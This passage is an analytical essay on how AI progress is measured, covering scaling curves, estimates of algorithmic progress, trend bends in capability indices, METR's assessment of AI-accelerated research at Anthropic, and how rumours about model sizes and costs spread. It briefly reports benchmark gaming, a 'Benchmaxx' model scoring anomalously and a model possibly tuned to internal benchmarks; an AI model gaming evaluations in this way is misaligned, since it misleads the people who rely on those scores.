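An average can also mislead because many public models are careless modifications of good ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below at each level of pretraining compute. The researchers used about 5,000 existing evaluations and evaluated about 2,400 more open models.

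They didn't use the single best score, because it tends to rise as people release more models and can come from a fluke or a leaked test. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH level 5, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8%.

One study tested whether the score attainable with a given amount of compute changes over time. It fitted a curve to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it, repeating this for periods from mid-2024 to March 2025. If methods had improved a lot, far more than 2% of the new models would have scored above the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On MATH level 5, the curve kept rising, mainly for models with a lot of compute.

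The stable result for MMLU-Pro agrees with the period effects that Mertens and colleagues found, which also stopped rising in mid-2024. The quarterly checks cover short periods, but the curves also remained fairly accurate for open models released as late as March 2026, except in mathematics.

The results probably differ between benchmarks because post-training can raise some scores more than others. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH level 5 and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A study that uses a knowledge test will therefore tend to attribute more of the improvement to pretraining compute than one that uses a mathematics test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH level 5, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11, although compute still dominated at the frontier.

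Holding model size fixed shows a larger rise in scores than holding compute fixed. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH level 5 over the whole dataset, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. But developers now train models of that size on much more text, which takes more compute, so better methods don't account for the whole rise.

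An outsider can use such a curve to check a claim about a new model. If the model scores well above the curve for its compute, something besides pretraining compute probably helped. A score on the curve is weaker evidence that pretraining compute alone explains the result, because models on the curve already have some of the best post-training of their time.

### The estimate of three times a year

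The best-known estimate of a date effect comes from the pretraining study by Ho and colleagues. Their equation predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of training text and its publication year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 per year, usually rounded to 3.

The estimate is much less certain than its frequent use suggests. The first version of the paper, by Ho and colleagues, gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The conference version gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or an improvement of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The researchers warn that larger models and better algorithms often arrived together, so the data can't separate their effects well. If some gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the improvement attributed to date exists only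 because compute also grew.

Later estimates differ partly because they measure something else. The 7.5-fold gain on MMLU-Pro is about 3.5 times a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and it includes post-training. Its estimate is therefore more comparable to the fall from Flan-UL2 to Minitron than to progress in the average model. Small models can also benefit from learning from larger ones.

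### Why compute and data can both get most of the credit

The regressions attribute most frontier progress to compute, while Patel and Han's experiment, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attributes most pretraining progress to data. Both conclusions can be right, because the regressions compare models whose compute differs by factors of thousands, while the experiment holds compute fixed, so compute can't explain any of the differences it measures.

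A rough calculation shows how the results could fit together. Suppose compute grew 5,000-fold while better methods and data were worth another factor of 7.5. On a logarithmic scale,

compute's share = log 5,000 / (log 5,000 + log 7.5) ≈ 81%.

If data provided two thirds of the other 19%, as in the fixed-compute experiment, it would account for about 13% and better recipes for about 6%. Data would then be the main source of improvement at fixed compute but a small part of the total. These percentages are only illustrative, because the experiment used tiny models and the 5,000 depends on the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5.

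The two kinds of study also define data differently. Training a model on twice as much text doubles the compute, so the regressions count the benefit of more text as an effect of compute. Only the benefit of better text can appear in the other terms. A company that trains the same size of model on ten times as much text has made a decision about data, but a regression on compute would count the resulting gain as scaling.

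## Reading a change in the pace of progress

Regressions on release date usually assume steady progress. When the pace changes, people often treat the date of the change as evidence of its cause. The best ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024, the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so many observers credit reasoning training. This is like arguing that a lower speed limit saved lives because road deaths fell the year it took effect. That argument is convincing only if the fall was larger than chance would produce, came after the new limit, and can't be explained by anything else that happened that year. It is much stronger if neighbouring towns lowered their limits later and their road deaths fell later too.

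### Is the bend real?

A line with a bend in it always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it has more numbers to adjust. In the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant checked whether a bent line fitted METR's time horizons better than a straight one, and another replied that it always would. The improvement therefore has to be larger than the extra numbers would produce anyway. One common test is the Bayesian information criterion,

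BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n),

where n is the number of models and k is the number of adjustable numbers in the curve. The curve with the lower BIC wins. With 12 models, a bent line has two extra numbers, the date of the bend and the new slope, so it must cut the squared error by about a third to beat the straight line.

A tougher test is to check how well a curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. They used four measures of capability: ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts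 to submit working code and no outside tools.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, but the researchers' main conclusions held when they adjusted the data to correct for this.

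This is good evidence of a speed-up but weaker evidence that reasoning training caused it. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the change may have been gradual. In Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, every model that set a record from September 2024 onwards was a reasoning model. Sorting the record-setting models into reasoning and non-reasoning is therefore almost the same as splitting them at that date, and any other change around that time would fit the data equally well.

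WeirdML was the only measure that didn't show an acceleration, as a straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. We would expect this pattern if RL caused the acceleration. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

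The scale of the measure can also create a bend in the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. If AI ability improved at a constant rate, time horizons would therefore grow faster across that range and then more slowly. Agreement between METR's measure and ECI is limited evidence that a bend is real, because both measures cover many of the same models and depend on what developers choose to improve.

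### When did it bend, and what else changed?

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model and the supposed cause of the faster progress, in September 2024, five months after the estimated speed-up in ECI growth.

The early date may come from the way people fit bent lines. A bent line has no gaps, so it can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose scores jump on some date and then also rise faster. If the new, steeper line is extended backwards, it meets the old line before the jump:

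years too early = size of the jump / increase in yearly pace.

ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If that is 90% faster than before, the earlier pace was about 7.4 points a year, a difference of 6.6. If the pace changed with o1-preview in September and scores also jumped by 2.8 points at that time, a fitted trend line would bend about five months earlier, in April. The April date is therefore compatible with a change that came with o1-preview.

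The change in pace is also compatible with an earlier cause. Participants in the METR discussion recalled that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that some people suspected RL. The earlier pace is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's intervals for the scores of GPT-3.5 (104 to 122) and GPT-4 (115 to 133) overlap.

Epoch AI lists three changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more inference compute, heavier use of RL, and models that write out their reasoning. The date of the speed-up can't be used to tell which of them caused it. At most, it supports the claim that the three together did.

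The explanation for a change in pace also affects what to expect next. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. A later update, discussed in *METR Time Horizons*, found a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly raising RL compute to match pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, that source of extra growth ends, and it will have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. ECI shows no slowdown so far, so either RL still had room to grow or something else replaced it as a source of growth.

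### Did the labs speed up in the right order?

If a new method changed the pace of progress, a lab that adopted it later should have seen the change later. Comparing the timing across labs helps rule out other causes, because they would need to have reached each lab on the same schedule as the method.

In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* applied this reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic. The industry's best ECI score began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab doubled its pace once, and whichever was moving faster became the frontier, so the industry as a whole didn't double its pace twice. The simplest reading, nostalgebraist suggests, is that Anthropic began large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI.

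Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of the first half of this argument. The table gives each company's average gain in ECI points per year, measured between pairs of leading models.

| | Before mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2) | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5) | 11.5 | 13.9 |

OpenAI clearly sped up in 2024. Anthropic apparently didn't, though the scores don't rule out a speed-up there too. The interval for Claude 2 runs from 106 to 125.5, so Anthropic's earlier pace could have been anywhere from about 5 to 25 points a year.

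A bigger problem is finding out when Anthropic adopted the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already reasoned at length in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points more than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from four months earlier. Over the next five months, Anthropic's best score rose by only 2.2 points. So Anthropic seems to have adopted reasoning training well before the late-2025 bend, and the training seems to have produced a jump without a lasting change of pace. The argument works only if the suspected cause is large-scale RL. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute it used for RL at each date, and the argument becomes circular if outsiders use the bend itself to date when large-scale RL began.

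### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main rival explanation for the change in Anthropic's pace of progress is that AI systems began to do much of the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

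METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On AECI, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

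METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. But METR was very unsure of that share, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

Of the alternative explanations, faster growth in training compute has the strongest case against it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident this was not the cause. METR has seen the compute figures, which outsiders haven't.

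A one-off jump is harder to rule out. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have had more compute than the trend predicts, or that Anthropic may have tuned it to internal benchmarks, and that later models might return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models that METR added don't fit that pattern, and they helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

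But a jump and a faster pace can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this also fit the data well. In that version, the extra pace is about 30% smaller than METR's estimate implies. dprkay also points out that METR's statement about compute may rule out only faster growth over time, not a single unusually large model.

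Chance is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, since the low end of METR's main interval is 1.5, but the low end of the alternative analyses is close to no change. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

The remaining explanations are AI assistance and the late arrival of large-scale RL. The public evidence isn't enough to separate them, since either would have led to a faster pace from late 2025. RL could also have started the speed-up and AI assistance sustained it, which would fit METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. The faster pace has lasted, but that isn't enough to show that AI assistance is responsible, because OpenAI's 2024 speed-up also lasted and AI agents were too weak then to explain it.

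One way to test whether AI assistance explains a change in pace is to work out what else would have to be true if it did. Cotra (2026) does this in steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. That assumes they normally provide between half and two thirds of progress.
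- Research on methods needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that labour would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might raise the figure to about 10.

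Anthropic's staff informally reported that using internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate agrees with the calculation, which makes AI assistance a more plausible explanation, but people are poor judges of their own productivity and the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Another test is whether other labs sped up too. OpenAI also has capable agents, so if AI assistance can double a lab's pace, OpenAI's pace should have risen a second time. On nostalgebraist's reading of ECI, it didn't. This favours the RL explanation, unless OpenAI used its agents less effectively or its gains from RL were fading at the same time. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence on the other side. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher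 quoted by METR preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

Anyone who doubts that AI sped up progress needs another explanation. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that unless hiring or growth in compute for experiments also sped up, the same research effort must have begun to yield more progress. The arrival of large-scale RL could be one reason.

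### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark indices mix pretraining with everything that follows it, whereas pretraining loss can show whether pretraining itself sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted a bent line to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out its unreleased model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR gets a factor of 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend.

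The factor of seven compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4, which makes the pace in 2026 only about twice the pace between those two models. Some of the recent fall also repeats progress that OpenAI had already made. GPT-4.5 had a better base than several later OpenAI models, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5.

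gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for both the slow years and the fast months. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which is a claim that rests partly on reports from outside the company, while its researchers went on finding improvements. Around March 2026, it fixed the problem and applied two years of improvements together. It also had spare compute, so it could quickly train a few larger models in succession. gw counts five or six months between the first of these models and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three or four months, so there was time for this if the runs overlapped. gw doesn't claim to have proved the account but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat", and criticises METR for leaving it out.

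According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This difference would follow from gw's account, since a lab without a backlog has less to release at once. The sizes of the two changes in pace aren't directly comparable because the test texts differ.

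Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could instead be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI's test sample is small. The change of tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 shows how an artefact could arise. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 equals about 0.877 on the old one. The fall since GPT-4 would then be about 0.033 instead of 0.006, and the curve would look less flat before 2026.

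### Why the capability indices didn't bend

If base models began to improve several times faster, benchmark scores should have risen faster too. Techkoll reports that ECI and METR's own index, MCI, show no change in slope in early 2026. In a December research note, three METR researchers proposed an explanation based on differences in how well models use extra output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Both indices let models use many tokens, so better use of tokens can raise a score even if the loss stays the same. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from token use before 2026 and mainly from better base models afterwards, its scores could have kept rising at a steady pace. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

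The hypothesis fits the earlier period well, since o1 and o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A rough calculation suggests that it can't be the whole explanation for 2026. GPT-4.5 scored 10 AECI points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the slower fall in loss would add about 8 points a year and the faster one about 56.

| Points per year | Before February 2026 | After |
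|---|---|---|
| Expected from the fall in loss | 8 | 56 |
| Actual rise in the best ECI score | about 14 | about 14 |
| Left for everything else | 6 | −42 |

For the totals to match, OpenAI's models would have had to become much worse at using tokens in 2026, which is hard to believe. The error is more likely in the assumed number of points gained for each drop in loss. Even if the fall in loss produced all 14 points, each 0.001 would have added only about a quarter as many points as it seemed to add between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This could happen if GPT-4.5 also had better post-training, if a better base adds less to a model that already reasons at length, or if the newest models improved more at predicting OpenAI's code than at other tasks. New base models may also need months of post-training before benchmarks show their full value.

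An evaluator could test METR's hypothesis by scoring the same models with a tight limit on output tokens. If better use of tokens kept scores rising before 2026 while loss stayed flat, scores under the limit should rise slowly until 2026 and faster afterwards.

### Ranking the explanations for the fall in loss

The table lists possible causes of the faster fall, starting with the one that the evidence counts against most strongly.

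| Possible cause | What the evidence can exclude |
|---|---|
| The 2024 change of tokenizer | It came too early to cause a fall in 2026, though it may exaggerate the contrast. |
| Chance | Very unlikely. The loss fell by about 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. |
| A later change in measurement | Possible. A tokenizer that split the code into almost a fifth more tokens would produce the whole fall. |
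| More training compute | Possible. OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind each base model. |
| AI help with pretraining research | Possible, but it doesn't explain why the loss was flat for so long before 2026. |
| Two years of delayed work arriving together | Possible, and it explains both the flat years and the steep fall. |

Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would settle the question about tokenizers. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the older ones, extra compute is enough to explain the fall. If they lie below it, better methods or data must have helped.

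That chart wouldn't show whether people or AI systems found the better methods, but later models may help show this. If the backlog of delayed work was the main cause, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up, whereas help from AI should continue and probably grow. OpenAI's unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall hadn't stopped by November 2026, but one more model is too little to show whether the fall has begun to slow.

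## Weighing rumours and statements by lab staff

The theory that OpenAI released two years of delayed pretraining work in 2026 depends partly on reports that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Much of what outsiders believe about training comes from such reports. A claim typically starts with an anonymous source or a hint from a lab employee. A newsletter or news site publishes it, forum users repeat it, and someone enters its figures in a dataset. Researchers and policymakers may then cite the dataset without knowing where the figures came from.

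### How GPT-4's leaked size spread

OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. That month, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, after speaking to eight people familiar with the company.

In June, George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, gave a different account. He said GPT-4 consisted of eight expert networks with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) called the rumour credible and said other AI experts agreed with Hotz. One of them, Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming library PyTorch, wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing such information privately. If so, his agreement shows that the rumour was already circulating but doesn't show that a second person had checked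 it.

In July, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter and research firm, published a longer account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). According to this account, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 experts of 111 billion each, and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. The Decoder updated its own article to say that the account confirmed most of the "already known" information, which The Decoder had called a rumour 13 days earlier.

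The two totals are nearly the same, since 8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion are both close to 1.8 trillion. But the accounts give different numbers of experts, so at least one of these people didn't have accurate details of the design. Both people may have started from the same total.

Reposts of the GPT-4 leak added errors but no evidence. The headline of Longport's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023) gave the model's size as 18 trillion parameters, although the text put it at "more than 10 times" the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens* repeated the leak and added definitions of the technical terms.

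The leaked details also give a figure for training compute. If two experts process each token, as SemiAnalysis reported, the usual formula gives

6 × (2 × 111 billion) × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Counting parameters outside the experts would bring this closer to 2 × 10²⁵. In its study of whether AI scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI says GPT-4 was "likely" around that level. The match doesn't confirm the leak if Epoch AI's estimate used the leaked numbers.

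Another estimate shows that sources can agree on total compute while disagreeing on the parameters and tokens behind it. In an online comment, Collet started from the earlier figure of 1 trillion parameters and estimated 1.74 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 2.9 trillion tokens if all the parameters were active. Compared with the SemiAnalysis account, that is about 4.5 times as many active parameters and 4.5 times fewer tokens, so the differences cancel and the compute totals are similar. Collet then used the estimate to judge a forecast that models would score 93% on MMLU in 2025, and found it plausible.

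Datasets make such numbers look more reliable. *Estimation* explains how Epoch AI fills in undisclosed details in its database and labels its confidence in them, but people who reuse the numbers can easily drop the labels. Some entries also depend on each other. Epoch AI inferred Claude 3 Opus's compute from benchmark scores, and its entry adds that the model is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4". If that comparison helps justify the estimate, an error in GPT-4's figure affects both models, and a graph that includes both contains less independent evidence than it appears to.

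By December 2025, the estimate of GPT-4's training compute was being used as a unit of measurement. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses the figure from Epoch AI's database to describe what a data centre can do in a month. If GPT-4 actually used half as much compute, the data centre could do more than 40 such runs.

The estimate also matters for policy. The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on models above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI keeps a list of those models. If the estimate for GPT-4 is off by a factor of two, the model could be right at the threshold. Epoch AI also projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Similar errors in many entries could change that projection, though a single one would barely affect it.

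The leaked size itself is probably about right, though OpenAI has never published it. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI's largest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, so Huang could have known, but he could also have been repeating the leak.

### A procedure for checking a claim

1. Find the first source. Follow the links back to someone who explains how they know, and compare their exact words with the version you heard.
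2. Count independent sources. Ten articles that cite the same newsletter are one source, and two reporters may have spoken to the same employee.
3. Ask what the speaker could know and what they gain by saying it. An engineer who works on RL may not know how much compute pretraining used. Staff have reasons to praise their company's work, and a newsletter that sells research to investors has reasons to be accurate but also to sound certain.
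4. Write down what the claim predicts before new evidence arrives, including what would count against it.
5. Revise your view when the evidence comes in, and don't keep a claim alive by changing what it meant.

The second step can be put in numbers. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at even, and each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Five independent reports raise them to 243 to 1, or more than 99%. If four of the five only copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

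A checkable figure from a named employee, such as McCandlish's statement about 10²⁶ operations, deserves more weight than an anonymous hint. A statement that disadvantages the company also deserves more weight. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors see where the company stood. He also wanted other companies to adopt the measure, so even this disclosure was partly self-interested.

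### The 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. He said he had learned this from talking to OpenAI. Cerebras was promoting a system it said could handle models of 120 trillion parameters, so the claim also helped sell its product. In late 2022 and early 2023, the number spread on social media, often in a picture of a tiny circle for GPT-3 beside an enormous one for GPT-4.

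A simple calculation would have raised doubts about the picture. Training a model with 100 trillion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 400 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Even at the AI Futures Project's 2025 rate, that would cost about $16 billion. A model that activated only some of its parameters would need fewer operations, but the people sharing the picture didn't mention such a design.

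OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly dismissed the number in January 2023, and later leaks put the model at 1 to 2 trillion parameters. The claim was wrong, though Feldman may have accurately described an early ambition. He was talking about a model that was still years away, and people later repeated his forecast as a fact about a finished product.

### The pretraining wall

In November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Reuters then quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He knew a great deal about OpenAI's earlier runs, but he had left six months before and now ran a start-up that was looking for a different approach. He had been more hopeful in 2023, when, according to the newsletter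 Understanding AI, he said that the data situation was "still quite good".

Some commentators took the reports to mean that scaling was over. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, December 2024) dismissed such claims as "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog assumed pretraining was already exhausted and predicted that AI progress would plateau by the end of 2025.

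In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave a more careful assessment. He agreed that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, the two largest known pretraining runs, didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute, but he listed other possible reasons. GPT-4.5 probably hadn't had effective RL, because RL is inconvenient on such a large model. xAI probably had worse algorithms than its rivals, and Grok 3 seemed too small to make the best use of its compute. Public estimates of that compute might also have been too high. He soon added that Claude Opus 4 and other evidence suggested pretraining was still giving substantial returns, though he noted that some of this evidence was only rumour.

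The forecast of a plateau failed. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2024, and the best models of late 2025 scored above 150 on its index. These gains don't rule out a plateau in pretraining, because reasoning training could have produced them. The loss figures are a better test. GPT-4.5's loss was lower than GPT-4o's, and the loss of OpenAI's models fell much further in 2026. Raschka argues that pretraining never stopped improving and just got less attention than RL.

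The claim that scaling had hit a lasting wall was wrong. The original reports made the more modest claim that OpenAI was getting disappointing results from a larger model in late 2024, and the evidence supports it. OpenAI hasn't said what caused the later fall in loss, so we still don't know whether more compute would have improved results without better data or methods.

### OpenAI's missing pretraining run

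The claim that OpenAI went two years without a successful larger pretraining run grew stronger as people repeated it. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) made an early version of it in *TPUv7*, a November 2025 SemiAnalysis article about Google's chips, and named no source. They used OpenAI's difficulties to show how impressive it was that Google had trained Gemini 3 on its own hardware, and the same article advertised SemiAnalysis's research to investors.

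| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Since May 2024, OpenAI had completed no successful full-scale run that it "broadly deployed" in a new frontier model. |
| January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science* | OpenAI had used GPT-4o's base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and had now fixed its "pretraining problems". |
| November 2026 | gw | It was basically "common knowledge" that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. |

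The first version of the claim covers 18 months and contains several qualifications. GPT-4.5 was a very large run, but OpenAI soon withdrew it from wide use, so it may not count as "broadly deployed". Readers soon lost these qualifications. On Hacker News, someone replying to nodja's explanation of training took the word "successful" to mean that OpenAI had tried. A year later, gw supported the claim that this was common knowledge by linking to the January article, from the same newsletter as the original claim.

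The Information's late 2025 reports on OpenAI models code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic may be another source. Forum users understood them to describe pretraining problems that OpenAI was trying to fix. The users disagreed about which released models the names referred to, even though OpenAI staff had posted garlic jokes around the release of GPT-5.2. The reports may also rely on some of the same insiders as SemiAnalysis.

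Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. We would expect this if OpenAI had no better base model in wide use, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tried to improve its base models and failed. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose to put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers another explanation, that companies lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers, and didn't have enough chips in one place for an efficient run of that size.

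The evidence therefore supports the claim that pretraining improved little in OpenAI's widely used models for most of two years. It contradicts the claim that no larger run produced a better base model, because GPT-4.5 came from a larger run and was a better base model. It is still unclear whether the limited improvement was due to failed runs, a shortage of compute or a deliberate choice.

### A new method behind Gemini 3

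Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed the model's gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training, with a "drastic jump" in pretraining. He was in a position to know, but he was also promoting a new product, and he didn't mention a new method.

Unconfirmed rumours of such a method at a company other than OpenAI soon circulated anyway. A forum commenter recalled that Sutskever had mentioned the rumours on a podcast, and suggested that OpenAI had probably used something similar in its next base models.

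Kourabi and Patel offer a simpler explanation, that Google gained significantly from scaling up pretraining. They also estimate that Google did little post-training on Gemini 3 compared with other labs, though they give no source. A chart of loss against training compute, like the one Raschka wants from OpenAI, would help to separate the effect of a larger run from that of a better method, but Google hasn't published the figures needed to draw one. The evidence moderately supports better pretraining but doesn't settle whether Google used a new method.

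### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

This number is unusually easy to trace. It comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, which listed the chip time for the final training run and multiplied it by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
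| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The report explicitly left earlier research and experiments out of its total. The total also excludes salaries, data and the difference between renting chips and building a data centre. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators treated the total as the cost of R1, or compared it with everything American companies were spending on AI. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, which again covered only chip time.

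Outsiders can check the original figure. V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the stated hours imply a utilisation of about 34%, which is within Epoch AI's typical range. The same compute would cost about $6.6 million at the AI Futures Project's rate. DeepSeek therefore paid a fairly ordinary price per operation, and the total was low because the run used few operations.

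The evidence supports $5.6 million as the approximate cost of the final run, but that figure is not the cost of developing V3 or R1.

### Asking the model

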